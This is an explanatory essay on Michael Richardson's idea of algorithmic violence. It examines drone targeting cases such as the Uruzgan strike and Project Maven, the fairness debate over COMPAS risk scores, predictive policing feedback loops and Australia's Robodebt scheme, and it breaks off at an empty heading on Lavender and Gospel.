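# Michael Richardson on algorithmic violence and automated decision-making

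## Who Michael Richardson is and where the term algorithmic violence comes from

Michael Richardson is a media scholar in Sydney who studies the role of technologies of perception, especially drones, in war and state power. He is an Associate Professor at UNSW Sydney and a Chief Investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Algorithmic violence is harm done through algorithmic systems, from discriminatory sorting to the selection of people as military targets. Richardson holds that systems that sort people by data can contribute to violence as well as record it. He did not coin the term, and it is one of several he uses for this kind of harm. Artists, geographers, lawyers and scholars of war have all used it, though not always with the same meaning.

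### From torture testimony to military AI

Richardson studied literature before he studied algorithms. According to UNSW's profile, *Associate Professor Michael Richardson*, he holds degrees from UNSW and the London School of Economics and a doctorate from Western Sydney University. His 2016 book, *Gestures of Testimony*, deals with torture, trauma and affect in literary writing. Affect, in the sense he takes from the philosopher Spinoza, is a body's capacity to affect other bodies and be affected by them, which is broader than emotion. Survivors of torture often cannot give an orderly account, and scholars of trauma treat that failure of language as part of the testimony. When Richardson turned to drones, he continued to ask what counts as testimony when speech fails.

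In the acknowledgments of *Nonhuman Witnessing* (2024), Richardson traces the book to two visits to the Freie Universität in Berlin, the first in 2017. On one visit, Jonas Bens asked whether drones might become nonhuman witnesses. A year later, Richardson gave a paper that began to answer the question, and Jan Slaby asked whether it would become a book. The Australian Research Council then funded the project "Drone Witnessing: Technologies of Perception in War and Culture" from 2019 to 2021 with an early-career award of about A$363,000.

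The book appeared in February 2024 and is free to read. Nonhuman witnessing is Richardson's term for the ways machines, places and materials register events and make a response to them necessary. The book's four chapters examine it in drone war, algorithms, ecological damage (including British nuclear tests on Aboriginal land at Maralinga), and the traces that dead and missing people leave in digital media. Richardson uses the methods of cultural studies, closely reading events, technical papers, promotional videos and artworks and building concepts from them. He does not test software or measure error rates, so his claims depend on how well the concepts fit the cases.

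Duke University Press quotes reviewers from geography, visual studies and media studies on its page for *Nonhuman Witnessing* (2024). They praise the book's range of cases and its vocabulary. Because the publisher chose the quotations, they are better evidence of who reads the book than of whether it is right.

Much of Richardson's work is now about military AI. According to ADM+S's profile, *Michael Richardson*, he currently studies the intersection of automation, military technologies and climate crisis. In 2024 he gave a talk titled "Military AI is Even Worse Than You Think". He also co-leads a project at the centre on the automation of public and shared space. He tends to treat civilian and military uses of automation as parts of one development.

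### Algorithms, models and automated decisions

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to a result. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, explains the limits of the common comparison between algorithms and recipes in Bellanova, Irion and colleagues' *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (2021), a written discussion among six scholars from international relations, law, and science and technology studies. Instructions for people never state everything they require, so a recipe relies on a cook who knows what a pinch is and can find the salt. A computer lacks this competence, so its code must be unambiguous and can only operate on a world that somebody has already measured and encoded. Scholars use the term datafication for that earlier step of turning people, places and behaviour into data that machines can process.

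An email inbox, one of Richardson's own examples, can filter spam with or without machine learning. A programmer might write a rule that moves any message with "lottery" in the subject line to the spam folder. That rule is an algorithm, but it involves no learning. A machine learning filter starts from many thousands of messages that users have already marked as spam or as wanted. A training algorithm searches them for patterns, such as words and senders that tend to go with spam, and stores what it finds as a large set of numbers, which make up the model. When a new message arrives, the software runs it through the model and produces a score, say 0.93. If someone has set the threshold at 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. Nobody wrote a rule about that message, and even the engineers may find it hard to say exactly why it scored as it did.

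Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make or recommend decisions about people. A model that sorts emails needs very little change to do this. Its inputs could instead be applicants for a flat, and its past examples could be tenants who did or did not fall behind with the rent. The model would then score each applicant, and the software would refuse those whose scores crossed a threshold. In a milder arrangement, the software only warns the letting agent, who decides. Putting an applicant in the wrong category can leave them with nowhere to live, which is far more serious than putting a newsletter in the wrong folder.

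A purely technical description leaves out the people who keep such a system running. Following Adrian Mackenzie, Richardson stresses that machine learning depends on human coders and on workers who label the training examples, often for low piecework pay. Even when engineers call the training "unsupervised", someone has to select data, adjust settings and monitor the results. All this work brings in assumptions about the world. Some are harmless, such as whether to shelve library books alphabetically or by catalogue number. Richardson places Facebook at the other end of the scale, because it allowed housing advertisers to exclude users by zip code and by other stand-ins for race, class and religion. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, such a system can use zip codes to exclude people by race even if it has no field for race.

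### Who first wrote of algorithmic violence

The artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha proposed the term in *On Algorithmic Violence* (2017), an essay she posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. She argues that people lack a word for "newer, often digital and data-driven forms of inequity", and she offers the term as an imperfect first step. By her definition, an algorithm or automated decision-making system does violence when it keeps people from meeting their basic needs.

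Spike Art Magazine, in *Dismantling The House Tech Built*, credits Onuoha with coining the term. Her own site and the magazine both give the date as 2017, while a catalogue entry for her *Notes on Algorithmic Violence* (2018), which leads to the same GitHub address, gives February 2018. Either date puts her some years ahead of Bellanova and the other five. Someone may well have used the phrase in passing before her, but Onuoha presents it as a new term and defines it, which makes the credit reasonable, if not certain.

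Onuoha's definition resembles an older idea, structural violence, which Richardson traces to the peace researcher Johan Galtung. Structural violence is harm that a social order does to people without any single attacker. A benefits system that wrongly stops a payment fits Onuoha's definition exactly. A missile strike fits it less well, because the definition concerns what people are unable to obtain, and a missile harms them more directly.

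Bellanova and colleagues, who study borders, policing and war, use the term more broadly. For them, algorithmic violence is about "the force of computation", a phrase they adapt from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Computation takes force to set up, since someone must collect the data and build the systems, and not everyone whose data is used can refuse. It also gives force to those who use it, for instance when its results help justify a violent act or change which acts are seen as legitimate.

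Bellanova and colleagues use humanitarian aid as an example of how data infrastructures can contribute to algorithmic violence. Aid organisations collect growing amounts of biometric data (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints) from vulnerable people, sometimes in places where states are also fighting insurgents. Bellanova and colleagues suggest that data collected by non-military agencies in Somalia may have later helped armed forces identify targets, though they do not treat this as established. If it did, a critique that looks only at the targeting software would miss the role of aid registration. They also examine the use of computer vision in security work and the institutions that organise, limit and legitimate algorithmic violence.

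The six authors disagree about what both "algorithmic" and "violence" mean, and they chose to publish their differences. Kristina Irion, the legal scholar among them, has the most serious doubts. She points out that the violent party is often a person or process around the algorithm, yet it is the algorithm that gets called violent. She asks whether "violence" should be reserved for algorithms that are harmful in both intent and effect, with other words used for unfairness, marginalisation and exploitation. She also sees a risk that the critique becomes meaningless. If nearly every use of data counts as violent, there is no non-violent alternative to compare it with, and the real benefits of algorithms are overlooked.

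Rune Saugmann, another of the six, accepts the aim of these comments but thinks the distinction is difficult to draw in practice. That seems right, but it does not remove Irion's worry, which matters most to anyone who wants a court or legislature to act. Classical tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, awards damages only where harm has occurred and the claimant can trace it to someone's action. A term that covers everything from a biased ranking to an air strike is of little use to a judge.

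In an interview with Evans in *Histories of Violence*, the political theorist Davide Panagia expressed a different reservation, doubting that algorithms offer new forms of violence as such. Even if he is right, the harm could be considerable. Housing discrimination is much older than computers, and software may change its speed and reach, or make it harder to see, without making it a new kind of harm.

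In his note on the term, Richardson cites Bellanova and colleagues, Sara Safransky's *Geographies of Algorithmic Violence*, Peter Asaro's *Algorithms of Violence*, and an article by O'Malley and Smith on "smart" crime prevention. He does not cite Onuoha there. The note is attached to a sentence that names two forms algorithmic violence can take, digital redlining and autonomous weapons. Safransky's work is closer to the first and Asaro's to the second. In redlining, American lenders marked certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as bad risks and refused mortgages there. Digital redlining uses data to produce similar exclusions. Safransky examines what happens to residents when software ranks the areas they live in.

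Asaro writes about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. According to Richardson, Asaro thinks we must ask how such weapons alter the balance of power between states, but also what it will mean to be human once they exist and what kind of society they would be defending. These questions are very different from Onuoha's, which is whether a person can meet basic needs. The two uses of the term are compatible, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. For example, a study of neighbourhood rankings is of little help in understanding how a weapon picks its target.

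### The term in Richardson's book

Richardson does not try to settle the meaning of the term in *Nonhuman Witnessing*. The exact phrase occurs only three times in the running text of the introduction and first two chapters, although these include the chapters on drone war and on algorithms, where readers would most expect it. The index has an entry for "algorithmic enclosure", his phrase for the way computational systems take in more and more of life, but none for "algorithmic violence".

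The term first appears in a list, where Richardson gives symbolic, discursive, infrastructural, environmental and algorithmic violence as examples of violence spread across many actors. None of these has an obvious originating agent. The harm passes through institutions, technocratic programmes or extractive industries, often in the service of a state or a company. This is close to the harm that, on Irion's account, tort law handles badly. The lack of an obvious agent also creates some difficulty for Richardson, who defines violence as purposive harm and so has to say whose purpose is at work.

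Richardson uses the phrase again at the end of the chapter on drone war, to describe Asaro's subject. He comes closest to a thesis in the chapter on algorithms, where he writes that algorithmic violence is much more an ethical and political problem than a technical one. If so, a more accurate model would not be enough to solve the problem, since the trouble may lie in what an institution uses the model for. This claim is important to his whole argument, but it does not define the term. He does not give conditions for deciding what counts as algorithmic violence in any of the three passages.

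Richardson therefore does not offer a finished theory of algorithmic violence. He concentrates on developing four concepts of his own, one for each chapter. Violent mediation is the part that sensors, networks and software play in violence by shaping what people and machines perceive and act on. Machinic affect is the capacity of technical systems to affect, and be affected by, one another and people. Ecological trauma is a rupture in the relations between human beings and the living and material world around them. Radical absence concerns the traumatic absences that circulate in everyday digital media. Richardson warns that the four "don't snap neatly together" into a unified theory. He expects different cases to call for different combinations, with violent mediation most important in the analysis of war and machinic affect in the analysis of machine learning.

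## How an algorithm can produce violence and not only record it

*Nonhuman Witnessing* contains an argument that algorithms take part in violence, though Richardson does not set it out in steps. Pieced together from the introduction and the first two chapters, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Violence is purposive harm, and it can work through institutions and technical systems as well as through blows and bullets.
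2. Algorithms in war do more than observe, because they pick out what someone will act on.
3. In wars that run on data, harm begins when a system turns people into data, before anyone fires a missile.
4. The sorting is therefore part of the violence, and the algorithm is both witness and perpetrator.

The claim that harm begins with data is the hardest to defend, and the rest of the argument does not fully justify the word "perpetrator."

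### Violence as purposive harm

Richardson defines violence as "purposive harm inflicted on people, animals, environments" and the ecological relations that connect them. Purpose separates violence from mere destruction. He writes that a police killing and a volcanic eruption may both end lives, but only the killing is violence. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that violence has an "instrumental character" (it is a means to an end, which an eruption is not) and kept the word "force" for the energy that physical or social movements release.

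A software bug is harder to classify than a volcano. Suppose a fault in a benefits program deletes a woman's record and stops her payments. The fault harms her, and people wrote the program, but the harm serves nobody's purpose, so by this definition it looks like an accident. If the agency then discovers the fault and leaves it running because it welcomes the savings, the harm begins to serve a purpose, and the same code becomes part of something Richardson could call violence. To tell the two situations apart, one would have to know what the agency wanted and when it found the fault, as well as what the code does.

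Richardson's account also includes structural violence, which lacks "an obvious originating agent". It is hard to see how harm can be purposive if nearly everyone in a society contributes to it and few of them mean to. One possible answer is that the agents exist but are not obvious. A minister sets a savings target, a manager turns it into a rule, and a contractor builds the software. None of them planned the whole harm, but each was pursuing a goal that the harm helps to meet. This reading fits the states and companies Richardson usually has in mind, but not harms that nobody wanted or gained from, and some structural violence is surely of that kind. He would have to leave those cases out or loosen "purposive" until it meant little more than "caused by human arrangements".

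Some philosophers would object at an earlier step, to Richardson's broad use of "violence". C. A. J. Coady, whose book on testimony Richardson cites, has argued for keeping the word close to its ordinary sense of forceful injury, because wide definitions group together wrongs with different causes and remedies and so encourage people to think they face a single problem. Irion had a similar worry about algorithms. Much of Richardson's military material is unaffected by this objection, since a missile strike is violence on any definition. The question there is whether the software that helped choose the target is part of the act. His civilian examples are more open to the objection, since a critic could call discriminatory housing adverts a serious injustice and see no benefit in also calling them violent.

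### From watching to selecting

Richardson's idea of nonhuman witnessing is that things as well as people can bear witness, whereas in ordinary usage a camera only supplies evidence. Scorched ground can witness an explosion, and so can the sensors of the drone overhead, if what they register demands a response. He concedes that the line between registering an event and witnessing it is unclear, but he declines to draw up criteria because he thinks a checklist would obscure the differences between cases. As a result, a sceptic has no agreed way to show that a particular machine is not a witness.

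The demand for a response is easier to locate with algorithms, because their output often goes straight to someone whose job is to act on it. Richardson quotes the political geographer Louise Amoore, who sees the ethical problem less in an algorithm's power to see than in its power "to perceive and distill something for action". One of his examples is Agile Condor, a computer in a pod that fits on the wing of a Reaper drone in place of a missile. A drone's sensors collect far more data than military networks can comfortably carry or analysts can watch. Agile Condor analyses the images on board and sends down only those that its software scores as worth attention. It cannot order a strike, but it determines which images the analysts see, and they cannot object to the omission of images they never receive.

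Agile Condor's developers reported better than 90 per cent accuracy at recognising objects in various tests, but one set of radar images they used dated from 1995, and Richardson says their papers give no indication of how the system would perform in practice. To show it in use, he describes a promotional video in which the software detects a gunman in a dark city and matches his face. The example therefore illustrates how a filter could steer a decision to kill, but it is not evidence that this filter has done so.

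### Harm before the missile

Mediation, in Richardson's sense, is any process that carries something and changes it on the way, as air carries a voice or a network carries video. He calls mediations violent when they are themselves injurious, "whether because they cut, target, exclude, define, categorize, or classify". His examples include weapons targeting, mugshots and colonial land registers. When a colonial official registers inhabited land as vacant, the entry helps bring about the inhabitants' dispossession as well as recording it.

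The military counterpart is the kill box, a zone with fixed boundaries and a time limit in which commanders have authorised deadly force in advance. Richardson calls it violent "even before it kills", because it changes the standing of everyone inside it. He also draws on interviews by Stanford and New York University researchers with people living under drones in Pakistan. One father of three said drones were always on his mind and made it hard to sleep. Others were afraid to sit together in a meeting. People gave up community gatherings and funeral rites, and passed phones to one another, because they had learned that a crowd or a SIM card might mark them as targets.

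These harms are real and reach people whom no missile has hit, but they depend on the missiles. The interviewees feared the drones because drones had killed people nearby, and a survey aircraft with identical cameras would not have kept people away from funerals. The interviews support the claim that armed surveillance does harm before any missile is fired. Richardson also writes of "the violence of datafication", which suggests that turning people into data is already violence. The interviews give less support to this stronger suggestion.

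If a program gives a man a high threat score, but nobody ever opens the file and he never hears of it, it is hard to name an injury. The state may have wronged him by collecting the data, and he was in danger for a while. Richardson could answer, as he does about the kill box, that exposing someone to death is itself an injury. That answer works better for the kill box, where commanders have already given permission to shoot, than for a score that nobody uses. Data seems to do harm only when a person or a connected machine is ready to act on it, or at least when someone has good reason to fear this.

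### Witness and perpetrator

Richardson imagines an algorithm in drone warfare that might "see" an activity, "decide" that it is threatening and "recommend" an attack. The quotation marks are his. He concludes that such an algorithm is "both witness and perpetrator", much as a soldier can witness a massacre he is taking part in.

Being part of the violence does not by itself make an algorithm a perpetrator. A rifle is part of a shooting, and nobody calls it a perpetrator. Richardson needs a reason to treat software differently, and the best candidate is machinic affect, in which training examples change a model and the model then changes what people notice and do. A trained model is a more active contributor than a rifle, which fires where someone points it, because the model may pick out a truck for reasons that neither its user nor its designer could give.

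Richardson accepts that calling an algorithm a "perpetrator" does not make it guilty, saying that only "anthropomorphic gymnastics" could ascribe ethics to an algorithm. The word must then mean something that shapes a violent act from within, without the usual implication of blame. Readers who find that confusing could say "participant" instead and lose little of the argument.

The reviewers have not challenged Richardson on this point. ASAP/Journal's *Review of Michael Richardson’s Nonhuman Witnessing* restates his claim about witness and perpetrator without disputing it. The reviewer admires the book's range and credits it with not treating every surveillance technology as inherently oppressive, but asks where witnessing of any kind can "stake its claim" when trust in science, courts and news is declining. Australian Book Review's *Inside meatspace* (2024) approaches the book through an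 experimental film about bodies and machines, and asks whether one can picture the body inside the machine without fetish or colonial fantasy. These questions concern truth and imagination. It is easier to examine whether software can be a cause of killing, and in what sense, by looking at particular cases.

### The Uruzgan air strike

Richardson opens his book with an American air strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. Three vehicles were carrying about thirty civilians through the mountains. The geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, describes them as mostly Hazaras, a long-persecuted people, travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work and families going to visit relatives. US special forces were carrying out an operation in the village of Khod, some miles away. According to the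 Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), American personnel in the air, on the ground and at bases in Nevada and Florida tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to work out whether it was hostile.

The Predator drone's video travelled by satellite to Germany and by cable to its crew in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida also watched it. The video never reached the special forces, whose commander had to rely on what others told him. In infrared, the passengers appeared as white shapes on a grey landscape. When they stopped to pray, the people watching argued about what the shapes were. They settled on the label "military-aged males", which, as Richardson says, made the passengers possible targets. The convoy later turned away from Khod, and one of the crew read this as a flanking manoeuvre. Two Kiowa helicopters, not the Predator, attacked shortly after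 nine.

The number of dead is still in dispute. Richardson reports that the Pentagon counted sixteen, three of them children, while villagers counted twenty-three and named two boys, Daoud and Murtaza. David Swanson, writing for the campaign group World BEYOND War, gives the military's count as fifteen or sixteen. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the military inquiry put the toll at up to twenty-three and listed three children among the twelve wounded. Gregory notes that the US Army made twenty-three payments to the families of people killed, which supports the higher figure.

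The inquiry blamed people, calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". It found that the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, although someone had spotted two children nearby. Gregory writes that one investigator counted nineteen passages in the transcript that suggested a wish to confirm the target, and thirteen in which the crew altered the analysts' assessments to match. The crew's commanding officer protested that the air controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike from the start. Gregory sees merit in both views, because others had already interpreted the convoy as a threat and the crew strengthened that interpretation when it could have questioned it.

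The convoy case is good evidence for violent mediation because it shows that an aircraft can be central to a killing without firing, through the images it supplies and the labels people attach to them. Its link to algorithms is much weaker. No machine learning model classified the convoy, so the case cannot show an algorithm producing violence. Richardson says that the footage "likely became" part of the archive later used to train image-recognition software, but this is a guess, and any such training came years after the deaths.

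An advocate of automation could even cite this case as support. Someone saw the children, but the crew's reports played the sighting down. Software that counted children and showed the number to the ground commander might have been harder to dismiss, although a crew that discounted its own analysts might have discounted a program too.

The Uruzgan case also tests whether calling machines perpetrators excuses the people involved. Richardson writes that the drone apparatus is so dispersed "as to make no one singularly responsible for any given strike". Yet the inquiry traced faults to a crew, two command posts and particular failures of reporting. The commander of NATO forces reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones. An Army investigation could not recommend discipline for an Air Force crew, but responsibility does not disappear when many people share it. Richardson agrees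 in principle. He wants to stop treating human actors as central without "doing away with human responsibility", and he stresses that responsibility for the crises he describes is very unequal. This is a fair reply to the charge that his theory is meant to excuse people, but it is little help to an investigator who must decide how much of the blame belongs to the analyst, the commander or the company that built the software.

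### Project Maven and signature strikes

Unlike the Uruzgan case, Project Maven involves an algorithm. Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, set up the project in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Officials said nobody had reviewed 99 per cent of this video. According to Richardson, the software was meant to recognise thirty-eight classes of object, count the objects and track some of them. Google was a partner but withdrew after its role became public in 2018. To produce training examples, pieceworkers on a commercial platform drew boxes around objects in unclassified images, while military analysts labelled the classified ones.

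A model trained in this way can identify only what its labels cover. If the labels include trucks and people but not funerals, the model will identify a funeral as a number of people and some trucks. Richardson adds that the model can also miss violence itself. It does not detect damage to the land, or an assault that matches no tag, even when the camera captures it.

The military also had too little video of the threats it most wanted to detect, so the Maven team reportedly built artificial environments and generated synthetic training data from them. Whoever designs such an environment has to decide what a dangerous person looks like, how he moves and whom he stands beside, and Richardson argues that assumptions about race and gender enter the model at this point. In Afghanistan, where men often carry guns, a designer who treats armed men of fighting age as suspect could produce a model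 that flags a village council as a threat. Richardson points to Datta Khel in Pakistan, where US drone strikes on such a council killed forty-four people in 2011.

Those strikes came six years before Maven existed, so they show people's assumptions, not the model's errors. Richardson describes a plausible way for prejudice to get into the software. The training data is classified, but someone with access could check whether this happened, for instance by comparing the model's false alarms for councils and weddings with those for other scenes.

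Signature strikes fit Richardson's argument most closely. In these strikes, the United States attacks people because of their pattern of behaviour or communication, without needing to know who they are. Drones collect data from mobile phones, software searches it for patterns of movement and contact, and someone can become a target if a pattern crosses a set threshold. Phones and SIM cards pass between people, so one pattern may combine the habits of several. Richardson cites Amoore on the random forest, a kind of model that puts each case through many branching series of questions and combines the answers into a single score. Amoore writes that such an algorithm "sentences someone to death". This description leaves out whoever approves the strike, but the software still does more than filter. Without the pattern it finds there would be no target, whereas analysts who know a man's name have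 a reason to pursue him that does not depend on the model. Richardson does not follow any one strike from the phone data through the software to the order to fire, so how much the scores counted in practice remains uncertain.

Maven has since grown far beyond labelling video. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a plan to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Many more military decisions may now start from what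 this software puts on a screen, which makes Richardson's question about selection more pressing than when he wrote. But the number of users does not show how many of them choose targets, how many strikes began with something Maven detected, or how often a person rejected what it showed.

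## The critique of automated decisions, from courts and welfare to target lists

Richardson uses courtrooms and police patrols to explain military targeting. His 2024 talk at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney, *Military AI is Even Worse Than You Think*, describes four steps by which an automated decision does harm. Past prejudice skews the data, a model turns the data into a score, a busy official accepts the score, and the decision creates new data that seems to confirm the old pattern.

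Defenders of targeting software often point to the human in the loop, a person who must approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Richardson replies that these systems "exploit our humanity", because people tend to trust technology, believe statistics and, in war, prefer action to inaction. As evidence, he cites how American judges used a program called COMPAS, but research on judges supports him less than he suggests.

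### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race, but one is about whether a parent ever went to jail. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared two people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had stolen $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater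 was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

Richardson retells this story fairly accurately, though he leaves out Borden's burglary charge and juvenile record. Two defendants cannot show a racial bias, but ProPublica also analyzed the scores in bulk. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial scores, and matched them to later criminal records. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people and counted both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk.

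| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe defended its tool with figures like those in the bottom row, which showed that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that the mistakes still fell more heavily on Black defendants, and both claims were correct.

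Suppose, for example, that police rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in one group and 300 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool labels 60 per cent of the people who are later rearrested as high-risk, and 60 per cent of its high-risk labels prove correct. In the first group it labels 500 people as high-risk, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. Those 200 are 40 per cent of the people who were not rearrested. In the second group it labels 300 people as high-risk, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly, and those 120 are only 17 per cent of the 700 who were not rearrested.

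Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors proved a general result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions for two groups. A score must mean the same probability in both, reoffenders must have the same average score in both, and so must non-reoffenders. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates (the same share of people who reoffend) or the tool predicts perfectly. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes a partial solution that keeps the scores unchanged and adjusts the high and low labels separately until the error rates match. This works on the COMPAS data, but a high-risk label would then imply a different chance of rearrest for each group.

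Somebody therefore has to decide who will bear more of the mistakes, and a better formula cannot make that decision unless it is perfect. This fits Richardson's view that algorithmic violence is more a political problem than a technical one. His charge that COMPAS was "biased, even racist" is defensible on one reasonable measure of fairness and doubtful on another. The finding behind the charge has held up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error that had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36 to 45 per cent, but correcting it barely changed the error rates.

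He also says COMPAS "wasn't accurate". The 61 per cent success rate ProPublica reported is the share of higher-risk labels that proved correct. ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS classified about 65 per cent of all defendants correctly, while predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right for 55 per cent. COMPAS did much worse on violent crime, where only one in five of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offence.

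### How far judges follow the score

Richardson says that overloaded judges tended to accept what COMPAS recommended "and sentenced accordingly". Borden's case does not illustrate this. Broward officials told Angwin and colleagues that the county did not use the scores in sentencing, but gave them to judges deciding on pretrial release. The judge in Borden's case raised her bond from the recommended zero to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail. The judge could not recall whether the score had influenced him, and said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

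Paul Zilly's case in Wisconsin would have been a better example. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After COMPAS's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the term by six months, to the eighteen months he said he would probably have imposed without the score.

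The county's denial may also be incomplete. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced. People with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than similar people before COMPAS, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Judges may have used the scores in sentencing after all, or pretrial release decisions may have affected later sentences. Because the study compares two periods, other changes in the courts could also explain the results.

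*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoided that difficulty with an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly selected the bail hearings at which the judge would see a recommendation from another tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge had. The advice had some influence, but it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the tool alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on too many people who would have committed no crime if released.

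Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. An earlier version of their study suggests that the judges used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and concluded that algorithmic tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

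Richardson also claims that automated advice gives people an excuse, and evidence from the courts offers some support for this. Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, argues that a lenient recommendation gives judges cover, because a mistake harms them less if the algorithm advised it. There, the excuse favoured release. But judges departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, so the advice did not help both groups equally.

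### How patrol records can confirm a prejudice

Policing gives the clearest example of how new data confirms the old pattern. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month. Out of habit or prejudice, the police send fifteen patrols to North and five to South, and each patrol records two crimes. The records now show 30 crimes in North and 10 in South. If software allots next month's twenty patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North gets fifteen again and the records come out the same. The police could not learn from these records that the districts are equally dangerous.

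In this example the imbalance persists but does not grow. It would grow if the software moved one patrol each month to whichever district had recorded more crime. After five months North would have all twenty patrols, and South would appear to have no crime. Richardson describes this worse version, in which police target the same communities further and the cycle continues, but whether it happens depends on the rule for assigning patrols.

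The strength of the feedback loop also depends on the crime. Victims report burglaries regardless of where police patrol, which should weaken the loop, whereas drug offences mostly enter the records because an officer found them. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to Black and poor neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The study simulated the software's recommendations and did not examine how any police force used them.

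Risk scores for defendants can have the same problem, since a rearrest is a police record. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) argues that, in the case of COMPAS, the recorded differences between racial groups do not reflect true rates of reoffending, because police attention is uneven. If so, a score can match the records equally well for two groups and still overstate the risk posed by the group that police watch more closely.

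### Robodebt

Richardson does not mention Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated decision-making, in the talk. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to look for people it had overpaid in welfare, by averaging their income. Suppose a woman had no work for half the year, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. She then found a job and earned A$26,000 by the end of the year. Robodebt took the annual figure from the tax office and divided it by 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. On that assumption she had hidden income while on benefits, and she owed the government money unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

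The government demanded at least A$1.76 billion in this way from about 433,000 people. Justice Bernard Murphy, approving a settlement in their class action, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 described it as "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The commission found that lawyers had advised officials in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. It also heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

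Hardly any of Richardson's four steps applies to Robodebt. The tax data was broadly correct, no model learned from past prejudice, and the scheme removed most of the officials who might have checked the result. The harm came from a sum that anyone could do on paper. Yet Robodebt fits his definition of violence as purposive harm better than many algorithms do. The government wanted the savings and kept the scheme running through years of complaints, so it is hard to call the damage an accident.

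In *The Automated Welfare State*, the legal scholar Terry Carney (2023) blames a reckless rush to digitise and a failure of governance, rather than automation itself. Earlier software in the welfare system had saved a good deal of work and prevented some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff. Appeals helped little because external tribunals corrected only about 0.05 per cent of the debts. In a Swedish student welfare programme that also dealt with varying incomes, case officers explained the calculation and let people correct mistakes at once.

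How an agency uses a score matters just as much when the software does learn from data. In Flanders, a tool that predicts long-term unemployment was 2.6 times more likely to misclassify foreign-born jobseekers as high risk. Carney points out that such a label could be welcome if it gives someone access to voluntary training, but harmful if it forces them into a punitive work scheme.

### Lavender and Gospel

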